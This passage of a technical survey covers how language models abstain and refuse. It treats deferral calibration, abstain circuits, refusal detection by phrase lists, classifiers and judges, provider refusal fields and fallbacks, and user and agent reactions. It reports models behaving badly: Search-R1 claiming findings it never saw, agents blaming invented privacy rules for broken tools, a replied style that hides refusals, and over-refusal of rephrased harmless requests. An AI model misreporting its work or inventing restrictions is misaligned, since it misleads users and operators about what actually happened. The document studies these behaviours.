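This correctly gives 0.95 for the ticket. But the ideal output never exceeds one half, because an expert's accuracy can't exceed 100%. A softmax can produce anything up to 1, and if a trained network outputs 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 150%.

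Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, show that with two equally likely classes and a perfect expert, the correct outputs are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferring. A network that put nearly all its probability on deferring would make the same decision and seem more sensible, but its outputs would imply an expert accuracy far above 1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. The implied expert accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

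They fix this by treating each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The deferral output $g_\perp$ gets its own probability, $1/(1+e^{-g_\perp})$, which training raises when the expert was right and lowers when the expert was wrong. This probability can't exceed 1, and minimizing the loss still gives the best deferral rule. The calibration error fell to 3.01%, from 7.58% for the softmax version with values above 1 reduced to 1. However, the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

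*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proves that any loss of this type has the problem if it treats deferring as one more class, and argues that the softmax is not the cause. Its own version uses a softmax for the classes and a separate formula for the deferral output. On ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with human labels, the calibration error was 22.9% for the original loss, 11.6% for the one-versus-all method and 8.1% for the paper's version. This suggests that estimates can be valid as probabilities and still be noticeably inaccurate.

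This distortion doesn't affect `[refuse]`, because each training example has one correct first token. A similar distortion does affect `[IDK]`. IDK-tuning moves at most half of the target probability to the token, and only when the model's top prediction is wrong, so the token's ideal probability is at most half the chance of an error. A developer could correct for this with graded examples, but the raw probability shouldn't be treated as the chance of an error.

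### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so operators ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what this reported confidence predicts. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

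Kumaran scored each confidence signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kumaran also used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated answers the model later kept from those it withdrew. Across eight models and four benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the later decision than for predicting correctness. The calibrated probability of the chosen answer predicted both about equally well.

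Part of this is expected if a model withdraws every answer rated below some level, because the rating will then predict the decision very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the ratings from the four models that answer without reasoning first and removed whatever the answer's probability could account for. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). So the ratings contain more than an estimate of correctness, and Kumaran describes the additional part as readiness to commit.

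The model's activations fit this description. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe read the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. It predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

Token probabilities aren't always better than stated confidence. In reasoning models, much of the uncertainty arises before the final answer, and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the answer's probability in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran didn't test reserved tokens, but emitting `[IDK]` is a decision to abstain, so its probability could also reflect readiness to commit. A developer can check this by comparing how well that probability predicts the model's later decisions with how well it predicts the model's errors.

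### Why a model answers when it should abstain

A model has a preference between answering and abstaining even without a reserved token. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, read it from the scores for the first word of the reply. They listed tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and counted all the rest as the start of an answer. The margin is

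$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t$ is a token's logit, $\mathcal{A}$ the abstaining tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ the others. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which means that its likeliest answering word was about 26 times as probable ($e^{3.25}$) as its likeliest abstaining word.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions: questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but for 27% of the unanswerable questions its sign still indicated answering.

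A language model computes these scores by adding contributions from many components in successive layers. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also pushed every gate towards open in one run and towards shut in another. The components whose gates did not move the way they were pushed form the "commit-abstain circuit", which is typically about 5% of all components.

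The components that favour answering are concentrated in earlier layers. Even on questions where the model rightly abstains, the margin builds towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, then swings sharply towards abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the correction comes late and is often too weak, not because they fail to detect the problem.

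Interventions support this only in part. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Much stronger amplification still did not eliminate wrongful answers, whereas strong amplification of the answering components almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. Removing the components that favour answering had the opposite of the expected effect, with far more decisions flipping from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to those components also helping to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

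The practical result is less open to dispute. A small network that took the components' contributions as separate inputs was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Adding the contributions into a single score had discarded useful information that no rescaling of the score could recover. A reserved token's probability could omit useful information for the same reason, since it is also computed from one sum.

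All of these tests used questions that nobody could answer from the model's input or from established knowledge. Their results apply to the untranscribed ticket, but not to questions the model gets wrong even though the answer is known.

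## How can software and auditors tell that a model has declined?

Researchers who can read a model's internal scores can often predict whether it will abstain, but operators and auditors usually have only the reply and any status the provider attached to it. If the reply is prose, they have to choose a method for deciding whether it is a refusal, and that method's errors carry over into every refusal rate they report.

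### Matching stock phrases

The simplest method is to search the reply for phrases that refusals often contain. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious fine-tuning, counts a reply as a refusal if "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or one of two other phrases appears anywhere in it. This rule would count "The customer is on the Premium plan, and it is not due for renewal until May" as a refusal and "There is no transcript of this call" as an answer. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe also misses the same word with a curly one, unless the software converts the apostrophes first.

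Looking only at how a reply begins avoids some false alarms but misses more refusals. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compares this method with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, on the same replies to unsafe prompts. In one setting, checking the opening phrases classed 53.5% of the model LLaDA's replies as refusals, while WildGuard classed 97.5% as refusals. For the model Dream, the rates were 69.5% and 91.5%. A researcher who relied on opening phrases could conclude that an intervention had made a model comply when it had only changed how the refusals began.

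Phrase lists also go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classifies the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts, using categories from pragmatics, the study of language use in context. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 40% and GPT-5.3 in 4%, so a search for "sorry" would find nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals and almost none of GPT-5.3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised in 40% of its refusals and Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models mostly refused without giving a reason, often with a fixed formula. Most of the newer models gave an ethical reason, and many went on to offer or provide something else.

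The study did not test phrase lists, however, and its results don't rule out using a longer one. About 90% of the refusals still contained an explicit phrase such as "I can't help with that" or "I won't write that". The Qwen3 models were the main exception, with 22% to 34% of their refusals implicit. But the phrases on a longer list also occur in answers. For example, a model on a support desk probably writes sentences like "The customer can't log in" very often.

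### Trained classifiers and language models as judges

A trained classifier learns to recognise refusals from human-labelled examples. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the request, the reply and instructions for classifying the reply. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compares both approaches with phrase matching. Its trained classifier came from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for safety refusals. Two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models and settled their disagreements by discussion, classing 94 replies as refusals and 106 as answers.

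| Method | Refusals found (of 94) | Answers counted as refusals (of 106) | Agreement with people | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 53 | 4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 87 | 13 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 84 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.88 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two unrelated labellers who use each label equally often as the real ones, then

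$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The phrase list matched 57 of the 200 replies (28.5%), and the people labelled 94 (47%) as refusals. At these rates, the two sets of labels would agree by chance on $0.285 \times 0.47 + 0.715 \times 0.53 = 0.51$ of replies, so κ between the list and the people is $(0.775 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51) = 0.54$. The two people had a κ of 0.81 with each other before their discussion.

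The phrase list would lead an auditor to report a refusal rate of 28.5% when the real rate is 47%. An auditor who knows the method's error rates can correct for this. If the method finds a share $s$ of the refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the answers, the real rate is

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{observed}} - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 53/94$ and $f = 4/106$, an observed rate of 0.285 gives 0.47 again. The correction recovers the total but doesn't identify the 41 missed refusals. It also works only if $s$ and $f$ were measured on the same kind of replies as those being counted, so they can't be taken from a benchmark of older models.

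False alarms matter more in ordinary traffic, where refusals are rare. Suppose a support assistant declines 200 of 10,000 requests and each method has the error rates in the table. GPT-4o would find 179 of the refusals but also mistakenly flag 185 answers, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The SORRY-Bench classifier would find 185 refusals and mistakenly flag about 1,200 answers. These figures probably overstate the errors, since an answer about a customer's plan is easier to recognise than a reply to a request for a toxin. An operator can only measure the actual error rates by labelling a sample of the assistant's own replies.

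Agreement with human labels also depends on which replies the researchers keep. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, WildGuard matched the human labels on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. But the comparison covers only replies on which the human annotators agreed, so it leaves out the replies that were hardest to label.

The same judge can do much better in one test than in another. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports F1 scores for refusal detection of 90.3% for GPT-4, 89.9% for WildGuard and 81.7% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's F1 works out at 93% from the table above. The two tests used different replies and instructions, so an operator who writes new instructions for a judge can't assume that its published accuracy still holds.

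Fine-tuning on the right examples can make up for a model's small size. On SORRY-Bench, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agreed with people at a κ of 0.84, and a model with only 110 million parameters reached 0.75. General-purpose safety classifiers did poorly, though the fine-tuned models had an advantage because they were trained on labelled replies to the same requests. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly advises that operators of deployed chatbots may need to fine-tune a refusal classifier, because public ones are trained on generic data and may miss the way a particular application declines. For instance, a classifier trained on refusals of dangerous requests might well treat "There is no transcript of this call" as an answer.

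*JailbreakBench* (2024), a much-cited paper, compared automated methods with expert judgments on 300 examples. The experts judged whether an attack had produced harmful content, not whether the model had refused. Phrase matching agreed with them on 56.0% of the examples, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4 and 90.7% for Llama-3-70B. Phrase matching treats any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and a third of the examples came from a test of harmless prompts. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using a refusal detector to judge whether attacks succeeded.

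Models used as judges sometimes refuse to classify a response. GPT-5.5, the judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, refused for about 0.5% of the responses, and the JailbreakBench researchers rejected Llama-3-8B as a judge because it often refused. The missing labels are unlikely to be a random sample, since a judge is most likely to refuse when the content is extreme. A second classifier can label some of the responses that the judge refused.

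### Partial answers, disclaimers and deflections

High overall agreement between annotators can hide frequent disagreement about partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal, and agreed on 95.8% of them. They agreed on 97% of refusals, 79% of compliant replies and 49% of partial refusals. The overall figure is high because 86% of the replies were refusals.

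Replacing human judges with a model doesn't remove the problem. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, uses GPT-5.2 as its judge. On where full compliance begins, the judge's agreement with human labels (κ = 0.61) was slightly higher than the agreement between two people (κ = 0.56), and a judge could hardly do much better when people disagree this often.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) tests whether models help users get around unjust or absurd rules, and uses a judge to sort replies into help, deflection and hard refusal. On 200 cases, the judge's agreement with two reviewers on this sorting was high (κ = 0.89 and 0.93). Agreement was lower (κ = 0.59 and 0.51) on whether a reply had engaged with the matter at all, because the judge found engagement more often than the reviewers did.

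Written rules make labels more consistent, but different studies choose different rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge rulings on several hard cases:

- A reply that only makes cautious remarks ("it's important to note that...") is a refusal, because the user gets no answer to act on.
- A reply to a harmful request that stays on topic but leaves out the usable details is also a refusal.
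- A reply that only asks for missing information is ambiguous.

Kirichenko and colleagues count a request for clarification as an abstention. If a model responds to the untranscribed ticket with "Could you attach the recording?", their study would call the reply an abstention and another would call it ambiguous, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* judges a reply by whether the user received the specific thing requested. In one example, the user asks for code for a Trojan horse, a malicious program that poses as a legitimate one. The model says it can't write code, then outlines the steps for making such a program. Under the paper's codebook, this counts as non-compliance because the user asked for code and got none. An auditor checking whether dangerous information reached the user would want to label it compliance.

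With these rules, two of the researchers agreed on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all in all 100 validation examples, and the judge matched their labels on 95. The two had refined the rules together over three rounds of practice, so people new to the rules would probably agree less often. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement in other studies comes from loose definitions, and that a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the rules used to measure it.

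### Reading the first token's probabilities

A program can also try to recognise a refusal before the model has written it. For example, it can add up the probabilities of tokens that typically begin a refusal, using a list like the one Nguyen and colleagues made for abstentions. Someone has to write and update that list, and it goes out of date for the same reason as other phrase lists.

*Do Stop Me Now* uses the whole probability distribution over the first token instead of the list. The researchers collected about 3,000 conversations in four classes: requests that a model should refuse, thanks, greetings and ordinary chat. For each conversation, they recorded the log-probabilities of every candidate for the first token. To classify a new conversation, the software finds the three recorded distributions most similar to its own and takes a vote among their labels.

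The F1 score for detecting refusals was at least 0.997 on three small open models and 0.999 on two reasoning models. It was still 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although their providers revealed only the 20 most probable tokens. An operator could use this method to stop a refusal after one token, or to send the request elsewhere without paying for the rest of the reply.

The scores probably overstate how well the method detects refusals, because the researchers took harmful prompts from a standard set and labelled them all as refusals without checking the models' replies. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising harmful requests, even where the model complied.

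In a small experiment, researchers asked each small model for a Black Forest cake recipe, once normally and once with a system prompt that forbade it. The request was harmless both times, but the prohibition moved the first-token distribution closer to those seen in refusals. Some harmless requests with missing material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, also produced distributions near those of refusals. The first-token distribution therefore shifts for several kinds of declining but doesn't distinguish between them, so an operator who wants to know the reason still has to read the reply.

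The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section to get a first token from the reasoning models, so the scores don't show how well the method predicts decisions that a model reaches by reasoning. A single token also can't show whether a reply will open with a disclaimer and then answer, or whether the provider's filter will cut it off halfway.

### What providers put in the response

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers stops a request, the response contains a `stop_reason` of "refusal", and usually a category and a short explanation. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and other harms. The rule on competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms and doesn't concern safety, so an auditor who treated every "refusal" as a prevented harm would count too many.

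Ordinary software can trigger the category for extracting reasoning. According to Anthropic, a common trigger is a field named "reasoning" in a JSON form. If an operator adds this field so that the model can justify its entry for the customer's mood, the whole ticket might be refused.

The category is null when a refusal fits no named area. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation may change, so programs should display it rather than search it. Billing gives an indirect clue to how accurate the refusals are. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in the biology, competing models and reasoning categories, but not in the cyber category. It says it charges for those three because it measures few false positives in them.

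The server returns the code 200 for all these refusals, which means it handled the request normally, and a refused item in a batch job has the result "succeeded". A dashboard that tracks only error rates would show no change even if the model refused every request, so Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately.

The same confusion can distort safety research. *Fallbacks*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists the status as "content_filter". By default, a declined task usually still goes to scoring and gets zero, like a task the model attempted and failed, so a researcher could mistake a strict filter for a lack of ability. The software has an option to raise an error on a refusal instead.

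Anthropic's documents conflict on whether a refusal that the model writes itself produces the "refusal" status. The page on streaming refusals treats such refusals as ordinary text, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's site, states that classifier blocks and model refusals both produce the status. A guide for Anthropic's agent software defines the status as the model declining and doesn't mention classifiers. An auditor can settle the question for a given model by sending requests that the model declines in its own words and checking the status.

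OpenAI's `refusal` field contains the model's explanation but no category, according to the company's programmer reference page *ResponseOutputRefusal*. To count refusals by reason, an auditor therefore has to classify the explanations with one of the methods above.

Some blocked requests leave no text to classify. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* counts a response as a service-level refusal if its body is empty or its finish reason, a code for why generation ended, indicates a safety block. Such refusals occurred for 9.5% of the prompts sent to each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, but for none sent to the open-weight models.

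The measured refusal rate depends on how an auditor counts blocked prompts and unclassified replies. Gemini refused in its own words on 110 of 200 prompts, and the service blocked another 19. The refusal rate is 55% if blocked prompts count as non-refusals and 64.5% if they count as refusals. It is 61% if the auditor leaves out the blocked prompts and two replies that the judge failed to classify.

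### When another model answers

Anthropic's option to run a refused request on another model makes refusals harder to count. If Claude Fable 5 declines and Claude Opus 4.8 answers, the final response has the `stop_reason` "end_turn", as an ordinary answer would, and the refusal details are null. A program that counts "refusal" statuses would miss the refusal.

When one model declines and another takes over, a marker in the response's content identifies both models and the category that triggered the change. A usage record in the response lists every attempt. The UK AISI manual states that the category is lost when a fallback succeeds, but Anthropic's current documentation shows it in the marker. The manual may describe an earlier version, in which case older logs could lack the category.

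Later messages in the conversation are harder to trace because, for about an hour, the service can send them straight to the model that answered before. No model declined these messages, so they have no marker, and the change is visible only in the usage record and the model's name. If the first of ten messages triggers the filter, the log might show one refusal even though a different model wrote all ten replies. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the model a developer requested will be wrong in such cases.

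The number of refusals that users see can also change without any change in policy. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal. An auditor would therefore need the record of attempts to tell whether an operator's refusal rate rose because the fallback model was overloaded or because the filter became stricter.

### What an auditor can establish

These records differ in how much they reveal about a refusal.

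| Record | Was the request declined? | By what component? | Under which policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose reply | Usually clear, after classification | Not stated | Only if the model mentions one |
| First-token probabilities | A prediction only | The model | Not stated |
| Refusal token | Usually, though the text may not match | The model, with the operator's threshold | A category, if developers trained one |
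| OpenAI's refusal output | Yes | The model | Only in the explanation, if at all |
| Anthropic's refusal status | Yes | A classifier, or possibly the model | A broad area, or null |
| Anthropic's fallback record | Yes, even if another model answered | A classifier for the requested model | A broad area, or null |

None of these signals proves that the stated reason for a refusal was the real one. A category such as "cyber" identifies the policy area that triggered the classifier, which is good evidence of the immediate cause. It doesn't show what in the request triggered it, or whether the request was dangerous.

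A reason in the model's own words is weaker evidence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 6% cited the model's rules or policies. Developers train models to follow policies, so many of the refusals that gave an ethical reason may well have resulted from a policy, but an auditor can't tell from the text alone. Khindkar and Povarova changed the stated reason by altering the model's activations while keeping the request the same.

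A more direct test is to remove the supposed cause and ask again. If a model seems to decline the ticket because the call has no transcript, the auditor can attach one. If the model still declines, the missing transcript was not the whole explanation. When a filter has reported cyber harm, the auditor could take the word "malware" out of the subject line and resubmit the ticket in a new conversation.

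The same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so an auditor should run the prompt several times with the transcript and several times without it, then compare the refusal rates. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found examples of this inconsistency in public conversation logs, including an identical request for a violent speech that Vicuna-13b both refused and answered. If the model declines 9 of 10 times without the transcript and 1 of 10 times with it, its stated reason, the missing transcript, was probably the main one.

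### Counting refusals in real conversations

Kireyev's study also counted refusals at scale, across 15 deployed models. GPT-5.4 mini was the main judge, and WildGuard replaced it when OpenAI's filter rejected the input. The two agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled. Labelling cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so cost is no longer much of a reason to rely on phrase lists.

The refusals are counted for each model under a single label that covers safety, policy and lack of ability. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of conversations whose first message a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, but we can't tell from this figure how many of those refusals were for each reason.

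A refusal rate also depends on whether auditors count conversations or messages. Kireyev labels only the first reply in each conversation. In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of all follow-ups to a refusal were empty messages, which made the model generate again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Counting every refused message would therefore include the same request several times and make a model with persistent users look stricter than it is.

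On the test prompts in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but 47% of those for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. These categories describe what the user asked about, not the rule that led to the refusal. An operator can count Anthropic's policy categories in its own logs, but needs a judge to identify refusals that arrive as ordinary text. To allow both counts, the log should store the full reply, the status and category, the model requested, and every model that attempted an answer.

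## What is lost when a refusal is only a code?

A program can easily count the tickets marked `insufficient_evidence`, but a support agent who opens one learns little from the code. If the refusal were written out, the agent could also learn that a recording exists, who can transcribe it, and what the ticket does contain, such as the customer's three earlier contacts.

A code can convey very little about some faults in a request. Ai2's article *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* gives the example "Name Earth's two moons". A user who received a `false_premise` code would learn what kind of mistake the question contains, but not that Earth has only one moon. A designer can add more codes, but can't add one for every false belief.

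### How software agents react

Most search tools return the closest passages they have, even when none contains the answer, so an agent can't easily tell whether the search found it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool declines instead. They ran 557 factual questions against an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, first intact and then with the answers removed. For the second run, they removed the articles with the answer and any other passage that contained it, so they knew which questions the index couldn't answer.

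On those questions, the tool returned one of five messages. The description given to the agents did not mention that the tool might decline. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the agents abstained. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | Average of three agents |
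|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, as usual | 15.2 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 24.4 |
| Passages with a low-confidence warning | 20.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 29.2 |
| The bare token `NULL_RESULT` | 83.3 | 96.0 | 25.3 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| An empty list | 85.6 | 96.7 | 25.3 | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| The token and an explanation | 90.7 | 97.3 | 34.2 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| The token, the explanation and a directive | 94.9 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 92.5 |

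The third agent in the average is Qwen3-32B, which abstained almost every time the tool declined. (The paper's text attributes the averages to two agents, but they match its tables only with all three.)

On average, the bare token raised abstention by 55 percentage points, the explanation added 4 more, and the directive another 9. Most of the benefit therefore came from the token itself. But the explanation was only that there were no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. It didn't specify what was missing, so the experiment doesn't test the most useful kind of explanation.

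The directive suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". It had the most effect on Haiku on Natural Questions, where it doubled abstention. But it also cut the share of questions that Haiku got right from memory from 17.1% to 9.3%. The low-confidence warning did little because the agents still relied on the passages that came with it.

The stronger models mostly ignored the refusal. With the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on 3.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1.4%. They answered from memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, they would have scored slightly better by always abstaining. But the scoring used string matching, which probably marked some right answers as wrong, so the two policies may be about equal. Answering from memory would be a much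 worse policy if errors carried a larger penalty, or if the question were about private data such as the customer's mood.

An instruction in the system prompt worked better for these two models, raising their abstention to 17.3%. For the three compliant agents, the same instruction produced only 32.3% abstention, far less than any refusal by the tool did. An operator who changes models may therefore have to move the instruction as well as reword it.

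Search-R1, a model trained to search using rewards for exact answers, abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was.

The experiment also assumes that the tool always correctly identifies which questions to decline. With Qwen3-8B, a realistic detector set to wrongly refuse about 5% of answerable questions caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. The agent's abstention rate then fell to about 26% on both sets, so better detection would help this agent far more than better wording.

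Words can also mislead an agent if they were written for a different reader. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines error messages from 150 widely used servers that connect models to tools. The next steps in such messages are correct for a developer, but an agent may be unable to take them. For example, an agent can't follow the instruction "Generate a new key in your account settings" if it has no access to those settings.

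### How people react

People have a clearer preference for words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* summarizes a study by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), *As an AI language model, I cannot*, in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that gave information or redirected them.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared reply styles using 3,840 ratings from 480 participants. Each participant played users with harmless and harmful motives and rated ready-made replies on seven-point scales. Full answers averaged 5.52 for satisfaction, 5.35 for transparency and 2.30 for frustration. The table shows how far the other styles' averages were from these.

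| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with a related alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction ratings by 0.77 points and transparency ratings by 1.53 compared with a flat refusal. The partial answer scored highest on every measure, including transparency, even though it was the only one of the four styles that concealed the refusal. Zheng and colleagues had designed it to look cooperative by giving general information without saying that anything was missing. A designer who optimised for these ratings could therefore produce refusals that neither users nor auditors recognise.

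In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a study of epistemic abstention, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 participants to rate 18 replies each on a five-point scale. When 2 of the 18 were refusals, a short explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When 4 were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Every group that saw both false answers and refusals preferred the false answers, even though participants rated them less accurate than the true ones.

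The explanations cited either insufficient or conflicting information. Nahar and colleagues assigned these reasons by design, so neither described a real cause, and participants were about equally satisfied with both. An explanation can therefore satisfy a reader without being true. Seeing refusals also didn't make participants trust the system's other answers more, so an operator can't count on users to see abstention as a sign that the system is careful.

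Satisfaction is a poor guide when a person has to take over the task. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured people's accuracy instead. The researchers showed 198 people 80 photographs from wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. A classifier had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its guess was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with its guess, and 20 with both the note and the guess.

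People were 58.4% accurate with no message and 61.9% accurate with the deferral note alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder. Showing the classifier's guess reduced people's accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the note. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

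In this task, people did better when told only that the model had deferred than when they also saw its guess. The guess was unreliable and didn't explain why the model deferred, so the result isn't evidence against giving explanations. For the untranscribed ticket, it suggests telling the support agent that the model declined, without adding that its best guess was "frustrated". Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other data or for experts, but two specialists who took the same test also did better with the deferral note.

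### Answers that are partly refusals

OpenAI has moved away from treating a safety refusal as a yes-or-no decision. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with two versions of a request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutral version but gave a one-line refusal to the slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information.

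The new training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, a reply receives the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks how to pick a front-door lock (the scores are invented). A full tutorial with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ earns nothing, and a flat refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1. A reply that explains in general terms why some locks are weak and recommends a locksmith might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, and earn 0.6.

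Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with safe completion and one with refusal training, and had human reviewers compare their replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

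In automated tests of biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The automated helpfulness scores are less informative, because the grading rules always give a flat refusal the lowest score. The reviewers had no such rule, so their preference is better evidence that partial answers help.

The reply about locks fits neither `[refuse]` nor `[respond]`. If developers label it `[refuse]`, a program that stops at the token discards the safe advice. An auditor who counts tokens will miss the partial refusal if they label it `[respond]`. A third token for partial answers would fix the count, but the user would still need words to learn what the model had left out.

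### Sending a code and an explanation together

An interface can return both a code and an explanation. The best messages in the search experiment all began with the token, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can attach an explanation to a refusal status. Many web services return errors with a machine-readable type and a separate description for people. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal in the text and adds an explanation and safe alternatives.

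The two parts can disagree, however. In Jain and colleagues' test, about one reply in 18 contradicted its token on whether the model was declining. The closest evidence on whether they agree about the reason comes from agents whose tools fail. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) sent harmless requests for business records to four models from 2024, then had the tools report success but return empty or damaged data. The correct response was to say that the lookup had returned nothing usable.

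With a neutral system prompt, only 1 of 396 replies blamed an invented restriction. After Singh added instructions to protect privacy and not to share restricted information, 15 of 380 did (3.95%). One agent, asked for a patient's allergies, cited "privacy and security protocols" that didn't exist. The instructions gave the models some reason to suspect a restriction, but an operator who read these replies would look for a policy problem and miss the broken tool.

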